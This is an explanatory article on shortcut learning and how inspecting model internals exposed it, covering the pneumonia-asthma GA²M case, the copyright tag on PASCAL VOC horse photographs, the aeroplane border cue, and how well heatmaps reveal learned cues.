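# Cases where inspecting a model's internals exposed shortcut learning, and what the repairs gained

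## What shortcut learning is and how people look inside a model for it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model scores well on a task by following a rule its developers never intended. Such a rule, called a *shortcut*, works on the data used to build and test the model but fails when an accidental regularity in that data disappears. The input property the rule relies on is a *spurious cue*, which correlates with the label (the answer the model should give) but has no bearing on the task. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Other image classifiers have recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and pneumonia by a marker specific to one hospital's X-rays.

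*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field's overlapping vocabulary, formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any input feature that isn't relevant to the task as people intend it. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Someone who notices a suspicious tag in a set of photographs has found a cue in the data, but still doesn't know whether any model uses it as a shortcut.

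Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature. Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the evidence and the bird would be the spurious cue.

### Clever Hans

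Researchers also speak of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to questions in arithmetic, spelling and music with his hoof, and his owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed the horse could think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes his tests of this belief in *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, 89% of his answers were right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

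Pfungst eventually spotted the signals, which questioners were giving unknowingly. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which made Hans start tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count reached the right number, which made him stop. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20.

Pfungst studied only the horse's behaviour. When he removed the cue, the horse lost its apparent skill, and when he supplied the cue himself, he could control its answer. Both tests have direct counterparts in work on models. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) used "horse" for a music-analysis system that only appears to solve its problem. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to image classifiers and warned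 that standard performance scores can miss such behaviour.

### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

The standard way to check a model is to shuffle the available data, train on one part and score the model on the rest. This is an internal test, because both parts come from the same source. It reveals when a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not when it has learned a shortcut, because shuffling spreads the accidental regularity over both parts. An external test, on data from a new source, may reveal the shortcut if the regularity doesn't hold there.

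*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates shortcut learning with a toy problem. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so a good score on those pictures doesn't show which rule the network learned. The network did very well on them but fell to random guessing on pictures that broke the link between location and shape, because it had learned to go by location.

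Training rewards right answers regardless of how the network reaches them, and when two rules both fit the data, networks tend to learn the easier one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that adding more data seldom helps, because the larger dataset usually has the same regularities.

Overall accuracy can make a classifier that relies on a shortcut look better than it is. Suppose a test set for telling waterbirds from landbirds holds 1,000 photographs, and the background agrees with the label in 980 of them and disagrees in 20. A classifier that uses only the background scores 98%, while one that uses only the bird and is right nine times in ten, whatever the background, scores 90%.

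| Group | Images | Background reader: correct | Bird reader: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Landbird on land | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| **Overall accuracy** | 1,000 | 98% | 90% |
| **Average-group accuracy** | | 50% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

*Average-group accuracy* is the mean of the accuracies for each combination of label and cue, with every group weighted equally. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the group accuracies. The classifier that relies on the background gets 50%, the same as a coin toss, but a developer who went by overall accuracy would still choose it over the classifier that recognises birds.

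Real networks are rarely such pure cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of this kind by combining photographs of birds with pictures of land and water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training got 97.3% of test images right overall, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Another network, trained to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the cue, got 94.8% right overall and 41.1% in its worst group. On the training images, both networks got at least 99.9% right even in their worst groups, which suggests that they had memorised the exceptions and learned little from them.

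But group accuracies can only be measured if somebody already knows the cue and can sort the images by it. The groups that matter are also tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used the same proportions as the table above and set aside 200 of their 1,000 images to choose between versions of a model. Each small group had only two images among those 200, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

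### Ways of looking inside

When nobody knows the cue, one option is *inspection*, which means using a model's weights, gradients or activations to learn what it relies on. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed slightly.

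An *attribution map* is a picture or list of scores saying how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they put in. The scores that arrive at the pixels add up to the original output:

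R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for image x, and each R is one pixel's share of that output. Shown as a heatmap, these shares may highlight the horse or the corner of the photograph. Each heatmap covers only one image, and it does poorly with cues that have no particular location, such as an overall colour cast.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they encode some property, such as the gender of the person in a text. A *concept direction* represents a property as a direction in the space of activations, where each image is a point. To find the direction for "watermark present", researchers collect the points for images with and without a watermark, find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets, and take the direction perpendicular to it. The dot product of that direction with the gradient of the output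 estimates how strongly the output responds to the watermark. Delzer and Bender note that all the images should come from one class, because the watermark and the true object appear together in biased data, and the direction would otherwise mix the two.

Someone has to think of a property, such as a watermark, before using a probe or concept direction to look for it. *Sparse autoencoder features* loosen that requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) explains that its training combines a reconstruction objective with a sparsity penalty, in the hope that each direction will match one idea a person can recognise. The training uses no labels, so a feature may turn up for a property that nobody thought of.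 A person still has to study what activates the feature and decide what it represents.

Other models are readable by design. In a linear model, each input has a single weight that is the same for all cases, so anyone can see how much each input counts, though this helps less when there are thousands of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, covers attempts to make neural networks more readable by training them to use fewer weights or features.

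All these readings can mislead. A probe may find information that the model carries but never uses, a problem that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as unresolved. Among other problems, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites proofs that no attribution method can have all the properties people would want across broad classes of models, and describes neurons in the language model BERT that only appeared to encode a concept. These readings therefore need a *confirmation test*, an experiment that, like Pfungst's, adds, removes or swaps the suspected cue and measures the change in the model's output.

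### Methods that stay outside

Researchers can usually confirm that a model relies on a cue without access to its internals, and several ways of finding a cue don't require that access either. They can test the model at a new hospital, cover parts of an image to see whether the answer changes, or sort through the model's mistakes by hand.

Methods that don't inspect a model's internals can also produce attribution maps. One example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It counts as an outside method because it treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. LIME greys out random patches of a picture, records the model's answer each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The patches with the largest positive weights in this linear model are the ones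 that pushed the answer towards the predicted class.

Testing a model on new data can reveal that it fails for some group of images without showing which part of the image is responsible, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They used attribution maps to locate the regions, then masked those regions to check that they mattered. Many investigations combine testing from outside with inspection in this way, so it is easy to credit inspection with something that a drop in accuracy had already revealed.

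### Four questions for every case

To see what inspection contributed, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

1. Did somebody find the cue by inspection, or by other means?
2. Did a confirmation test show that the model used it?
3. Did anyone repair the model, by changing its data, training or weights to stop it relying on the cue?
4. Did they measure the gain on data where the cue no longer helps?

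A repair that removes a shortcut can lower accuracy on held-out data from the same source but raise it on data from elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words with no connection to either subject, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A version trained without many of these words classified only 88.6% of held-out posts correctly. On web pages about the same two subjects, which the researchers had gathered separately, it scored 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original.

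The same paper introduced the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues built this fault in on purpose, though people often cite it as a shortcut that an explanation uncovered. They picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

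They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 12 of the 27 named snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the model. After seeing LIME's maps for the same pictures, 25 named snow and 3 trusted it. Some of that change may have come from looking at the images a second time, since the paper describes no comparison group that looked twice without the maps. The cue was also unusually easy to spot, because two of the ten pictures were exceptions (a wolf without snow and a husky with it), compared with 20 in 1,000 in the bird example. The experiment is good evidence that a map helps people recognise a planted fault, but it did not uncover an unknown one, and LIME worked from outside the model.

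## Asthma in a model of pneumonia deaths

In the mid-1990s a research project in the United States tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, and doctors could treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and often safer. One method produced if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

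*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors who relied on a rule that asthma lowers risk might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

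### The network nobody could check

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside them, but the researchers assumed they had learned it too, because they were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so look low-risk. The project used logistic regression, a linear model, instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

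It isn't clear how much this caution reduced accuracy. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guesswork). They report 0.86 for the neural networks and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of only about 0.02 on another. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight models on the second dataset in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), measuring the share of patients predicted to survive who died. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and no model differed reliably from logistic regression. The neural network in the 1997 study predicted only one outcome, though, whereas Caruana and colleagues refer to networks trained on several tasks at once.

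The 1997 paper supports the account of why the network was a problem. It says it is difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned", or to add medical knowledge that the training data lacks. But the asthma rule doesn't appear in that paper or in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which describes the rule-learning system. The story of the rule therefore rests on the later account by Caruana, a co-author of the 1997 paper. Reading the rules can't have been quick, since the versions of the system that Cooper and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 of them.

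### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a *generalized additive model* (GAM), extended with terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if they survived, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a *shape function*, a curve that shows how much one input, such as age, raises or lowers the log-odds. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but here it can bend or jump. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and people can view it as a heatmap. With the pair terms, the model is called a GA²M.

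The training method builds each curve from many small decision trees. It fits the single-input curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each explains. The researchers kept 10 pairs, which together with the 46 single inputs made 56 graphs.

A clinician reads a prediction by looking up the patient's value on each graph and adding the scores to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if every other score is zero. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another point, which raises the risk to at least about 30%.

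The graph for asthma has two values, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the value for "yes" is below zero. A clinician can set both values to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or change them so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither edit changes the other graphs. If the developers instead removed asthma from the inputs and retrained the model, related inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease could absorb part of its effect.

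Such a graph also serves as a confirmation test, because it establishes that the model uses the input. A heatmap or a probe would leave that in doubt. Switching asthma from "no" to "yes" while holding everything else fixed changes the log-odds by exactly the difference between the two heights on the graph, plus the change in any pair term that includes asthma.

### Accuracy and other suspect terms

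The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. The inputs were findings such as age, blood tests and a doctor's reading of the chest X-ray, but not the X-ray images. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of each model.

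| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA²M, the readable model, scored highest on pneumonia and fell 0.0002 short of the top score on readmission. The table has no neural network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put the 1990s networks at roughly 0.86, level with the GA²M. Much of the GA²M's lead over logistic regression came from using continuous values directly. Medical experts had divided inputs such as age into bands for logistic regression, and the GA²M's score fell by about 0.01 when it had to use the same bands.

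The GA²M also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Its graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed it. The age graph was also odd, with risk jumping at 67 and 86 and dropping after 100, where there were very few patients.

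The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Caruana and colleagues present this as a surprise they discovered through the graph, though Cooper and colleagues had documented the coding in 1997.

A person can read all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read one by one, so the paper looks closely at its age graph and at the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. The remaining terms could easily include a misleading one.

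### What the repair gained

Caruana and colleagues describe how to repair the asthma term but report no accuracy for a repaired model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit a model by dragging, smoothing or deleting parts of its graphs. A machine-learning researcher used it to edit a pneumonia model trained on the same data, after discussing each change with a physician and two other colleagues. The researcher deleted the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatics an average risk, and called this conservative because the true risk might be higher. The paper doesn't report that accuracy rose.

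They do give a figure for another edit. Removing the drop in risk after age 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients affected, the edited model wrongly classified two more survivors as deaths.

Editing the asthma term would probably cause a small loss of this kind too. The test patients were treated the same way as the training patients, so asthma was also associated with survival among them, and ignoring that association makes predictions less accurate. Every patient in the data was also in hospital, so any such model relies on an assumption that Cooper and colleagues state, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption probably fails for asthma. Cooper and colleagues rule out the ideal check, randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, as unethical.

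The repair produced no measured gain in accuracy, so its benefit rests on clinical judgement. That judgement is sound, because asthma affects the airways and wrongly sending a patient home could kill them. But the data can't show how high the redrawn asthma term should be. Wang and colleagues regard accuracy on held-out data as secondary, and planned to monitor a similarly edited sepsis model in a large hospital, which would be a more direct test.

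Only one of the seven data scientists in their study of the tool reported a measurable gain. This participant, who worked in finance, had found that smoothing out small bumps and making curves only rise or only fall improved accuracy once models were in use, but the paper gives no figures.

The participants also disagreed about what needed fixing. A model of loan repayment gave people with almost no debt slightly worse scores than people with a little. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, because such applicants may have little experience with loans, but two of those five still flattened the curve. One of the two worried that "anyone behind the model" could add whatever relationship they wanted.

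Editing a model can also remove a real pattern. Wang and colleagues smoothed out the jump in risk at age 86, although Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, warns that smoothing may reduce accuracy and hide real jumps, such as one in mortality around retirement age.

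### A shortcut or an effect of treatment?

Like a shortcut, the asthma rule works on held-out data but could fail in use. Unlike a copyright tag, which is a spurious cue, asthma does bear on how dangerous pneumonia is. Its link with survival would probably hold at any hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care, so an external test there would not expose the problem. The link breaks when doctors start to treat asthmatics differently, and the model's purpose was to change treatment.

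The underlying problem is that the label records whether patients died after the care they received, whereas doctors need to know who would die at home. The asthma term would be worth keeping unchanged in a model used to forecast deaths among inpatients under existing care.

This is usually called confounding by treatment, though strictly the treatment is a step between asthma and survival, not a common cause of both. None of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) considers retraining the model with an added input for the care patients received, and predicts that asthma by itself would then raise the predicted risk. That would be a better repair than deleting the asthma term, because the data would help to set the term's value. But it would work only if enough asthmatics in the data had not received intensive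 care, and it still couldn't show what happens to asthmatics who stay at home.

### The cost of readability since 2015

Caruana and colleagues argued more broadly that a readable model can match an unreadable one on tabular data. Much of the later evidence concerns the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as Microsoft Research's modern form of the GAM. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on one set of inputs, compared with 0.8439 for the boosted-tree method CatBoost and 0.8440 for the best neural model. These gaps are well within the 0.005 margin the researchers set in advance.

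Liu and Yang (2026) found much the same in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using data from a large stroke trial. The explainable boosting machine and logistic regression both predicted death or dependency at six months with an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.791 for a neural network. The test patients had joined the trial later than the training patients, which makes this a somewhat harder test than a random split.

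Additive models don't always match the accuracy of unreadable ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that they lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an unreadable model reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a generalized additive model (GAM). That GAM used splines (smooth curves), which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from trees, so the choice of curve may explain part of the gap.

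Unreadable models have also improved. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained to make predictions on new tables without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores across 49 datasets of 0.854 for one of them, TabPFN, and 0.828 for boosted trees. A GAM that only matches boosted trees would now score below these models on many such datasets. In the cardiovascular study, however, the best neural model was a tabular foundation model, and it led by only 0.001.

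Language models may also weaken the 1990s argument that nobody can check an unreadable model. Researchers first used them to read the graphs of readable models. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 summarised a GAM of pneumonia deaths and looked for surprising patterns in it. Liu and Yang then tried an audit that doesn't need a readable model. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, in some cases by reversing the effect of a known risk factor, as in the asthma problem. GPT-6 Astra could only send in made-up patients and see the predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, though the people who wrote it knew what kinds to look for.

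The language model also reported many doubtful problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were patterns that were in the model but too small to count as problems, while 15% of the 1,089 weren't in the model at all. An audit like this might well have caught the asthma pattern in the 1990s networks, but someone who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics would still have had to explain it.

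## The copyright tag on horse photographs

In a well-known case of shortcut learning in image classification, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a model that used a copyright tag on photographs to recognise horses. The model was a *Fisher vector classifier*, an older kind of image classifier, though people usually describe it as a neural network. The neural network that the study compared it with relied on the horse and its rider.

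The discovery was also older than the 2019 paper that made it famous. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already reported the tag after comparing the same two models. (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.)

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The researchers tested both models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier measures the pattern of light and dark in many small patches of a photograph and summarises how those patterns differ from 256 typical ones. It does this for the whole image and for seven sections of it, then feeds the numbers into a separate linear yes-or-no detector for each kind of object. The neural network had been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, before the researchers trained it further on PASCAL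 images.

The older Fisher vector classifier and the network had almost the same average precision on horses, at 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision reaches 100% when a model ranks every photograph of a horse above every photograph without one. Across all 20 objects, the two models averaged 59.99% and 72.12%, and the gap was much wider for some animals, such as sheep (49.58% and 74.04%). Anyone looking for faults by comparing these scores would have started with sheep, birds and dogs, and would have concluded that the Fisher vector classifier was unusually good at horses.

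On one photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the other model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. They then found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs, which came from the same horse-themed website. The average of many horse heatmaps was bright in the same corner, so the pattern was not limited to the first photograph.

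Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues think nobody would have found them without a method like theirs, though they concede that a very attentive person might have spotted them in the photographs. Their claim can't be tested, but this is still a clear case of inspection finding a cue that nobody suspected, with no drop in accuracy to prompt the search.

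The tag can't account for the whole score, though, because a detector that responded only to the tag would find at most a fifth of the horses.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had introduced a few months before the first report of the tag. As described earlier, it passes the output score, or "relevance", back through the model to the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same at every layer. Many ways of sharing it out would satisfy this conservation rule, including some that make no sense as explanations. The method therefore also needs a propagation rule. The basic one gives each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed:

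Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ ] Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer, so aᵢwᵢⱼ is i's contribution to j. The fraction is i's share of j's total input, and multiplying it by Rⱼ, the relevance of unit j, gives the relevance that i receives from j. The relevance of unit i is the sum of these amounts over every unit j it connects to.

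For example, a tiny "horse" detector might have three inputs, the tag, the horse and the grass, each with a value of 1. Two middle units, A and B, each add up what they receive and output the total, or zero if the total is negative. A receives 3 from the tag and 1 from the horse, which makes 4. B receives 2 from the horse and −1 from the grass, which makes 1. The detector's output is twice A plus B, or 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, so A has a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 1. Each unit's relevance is then divided among its inputs as follows.

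| Input | From unit A | From unit B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 3/4 × 8 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Horse | 1/4 × 8 = 2 | 2/1 × 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Grass | 0 | −1/1 × 1 = −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The relevances add up to the output of 9. The tag has the largest share, and the grass counts slightly against "horse".

An input's relevance doesn't always equal the drop in output from removing it. Without the tag, the output would fall from 9 to 3, a drop of 6, which equals the tag's relevance. Without the horse, B's total would be negative, so B would pass on zero and the output would fall to 6. That is a drop of only 3, although the horse's relevance is 4. To find the effect of removing an input, someone has to remove it and run the model again.

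The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. One remedy is to add a constant, ε, to the size of that number. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues found that this gave the best heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier, even though the relevance scores no longer add up exactly to the output. To check these heatmaps, they scrambled parts of images in order of relevance, and the model's score fell faster than when the order was random.

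### Cutting and pasting the tag

The researchers edited photographs to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer detected a horse. The same edit barely changed the network's output. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the edited one as a horse.

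Pfungst ran the same two tests on Clever Hans, removing the cue and then supplying it deliberately. The second test is especially convincing here. Removing a tag might disturb a photograph in other ways, but it is hard to see why a model that didn't use the tag would classify a car with one as a horse.

The paper shows these edits on individual photographs and doesn't count how many horses the model would miss if every tag were removed. It does compare tagged and untagged horse photographs across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network's results. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits because tagged photographs may differ from untagged ones in other ways.

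Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why only the Fisher vector classifier learned the shortcut. It summarises sections of the image separately, which makes it easy to put weight on something that always appears near the same corner, and it was trained on a small set of photographs with little variety. The neural network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

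The network may also have had less opportunity to learn the tag. The Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, but the network's additional training used the 2012 edition, and the paper doesn't report how common the tag was there. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that neural networks in general resist such cues.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and an unusual pattern is easy to miss among thousands of images. The 2019 paper's main new method, *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person can study a few from each. It has four steps:

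1. Make a heatmap for every image of one class, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, for example 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most like it.
4. Work out how many well-separated groups the links form.

The last step uses a matrix, L = D − W. The entry of W for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 if not, and D lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a faint link with a tenth of the normal strength joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. There is now only one exact zero, but the jump after the second value still reveals two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the researchers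 look for such a jump. (They use a rescaled version of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse:

- the horse and its rider
- the tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding
- the tag in wide photographs

When the researchers applied the same analysis to the photographs or to the network's heatmaps, they found only one main group. Sorting the photographs by appearance would therefore not have isolated the tag.

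Lapuschkin and colleagues describe this summary as produced "without any human interaction", but somebody still had to look at the groups and recognise what each had in common. They had also known about the tag since 2015, so the horse result shows that SpRAy can recover a known cue, which is less impressive than finding a new one.

### Blue borders on aeroplanes

SpRAy did find a new cue, this time in the neural network. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Aeroplane photographs often have plain blue sky along the top and bottom, so the filling formed smooth blue bands. SpRAy singled out a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted those bands. The researchers had missed the cue when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

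To confirm it, they filled the space in other ways and measured the change in the network's score for "aeroplane". Mirroring the picture, cropping it, or filling the space with a plain colour or random noise all lowered the average score for aeroplane photographs, and noise lowered it the most. Noise also removed the highlighted bands from the heatmaps but left the part showing the actual photograph almost unchanged.

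They then tried this on photographs without aeroplanes. Sky-coloured filling raised the "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Filling the top and bottom had a larger effect than filling the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned about sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that such a network might report aeroplanes if a camera were pointed at an empty sky.

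This cue was weaker than the copyright tag. The network mostly used the aeroplane itself, and the paper doesn't report how many classifications depended on the borders. But the discovery is stronger evidence for the value of inspection than the horse result, because the researchers didn't know about the cue even though they had created it themselves and had already searched the heatmaps for faults.

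### What the researchers repaired

Lapuschkin and colleagues repaired neither model. They suggest that developers could correct the border problem in the network's next version by changing the data or how they prepare it. The 2015 paper recommends choosing a different model or adding data so that the tag no longer helps. Neither paper retrains a model without the cue, so neither reports a gain in accuracy. Later researchers did repair neural networks that relied on similar tags.

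A repair might well have lowered the benchmark score for horses, since about a fifth of the horse test photographs also had the tag. Any benefit would have appeared on horse photographs from other sources, which the researchers didn't collect.

The heatmaps, unlike the scores alone, gave developers a good reason to prefer the network for horses. But most would have chosen it anyway because it was more accurate overall.

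### Do heatmaps show what a model has learned?

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the usual lesson from this case, that a heatmap can reveal what a model has learned. They suspected that heatmaps might highlight a watermark simply because it stands out, even if the model has not learned to use it.

They trained small neural networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the data. In the confounded version, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the balanced version, the logo appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The third version had no logos.

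They next made heatmaps of the same test photographs with and without the logo, using five attribution methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each heatmap they calculated the relative importance of the logo area:

relative importance = (average importance of a pixel in the logo area) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole image)

The table gives each network's AUC, which measures how well the network ranks dogs above cats. It also gives the average relative importance of the logo area in dog photographs, computed with the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation. A value of 2 means that pixels in the logo area count for twice as much as the average pixel.

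| Training data | AUC, confounded test | AUC, balanced test | Importance, logo present | Importance, logo absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.84 | 1.15 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| No logos | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.17 | 1.21 |

The AUC of the networks trained on confounded data fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the logo stopped being informative, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The balanced networks showed no such drop. Yet the heatmaps highlighted the logo to a similar degree in both, and most strongly in networks that had never seen a logo in training. Even an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, gave the logo area a relative importance of 1.58 on the same photographs.

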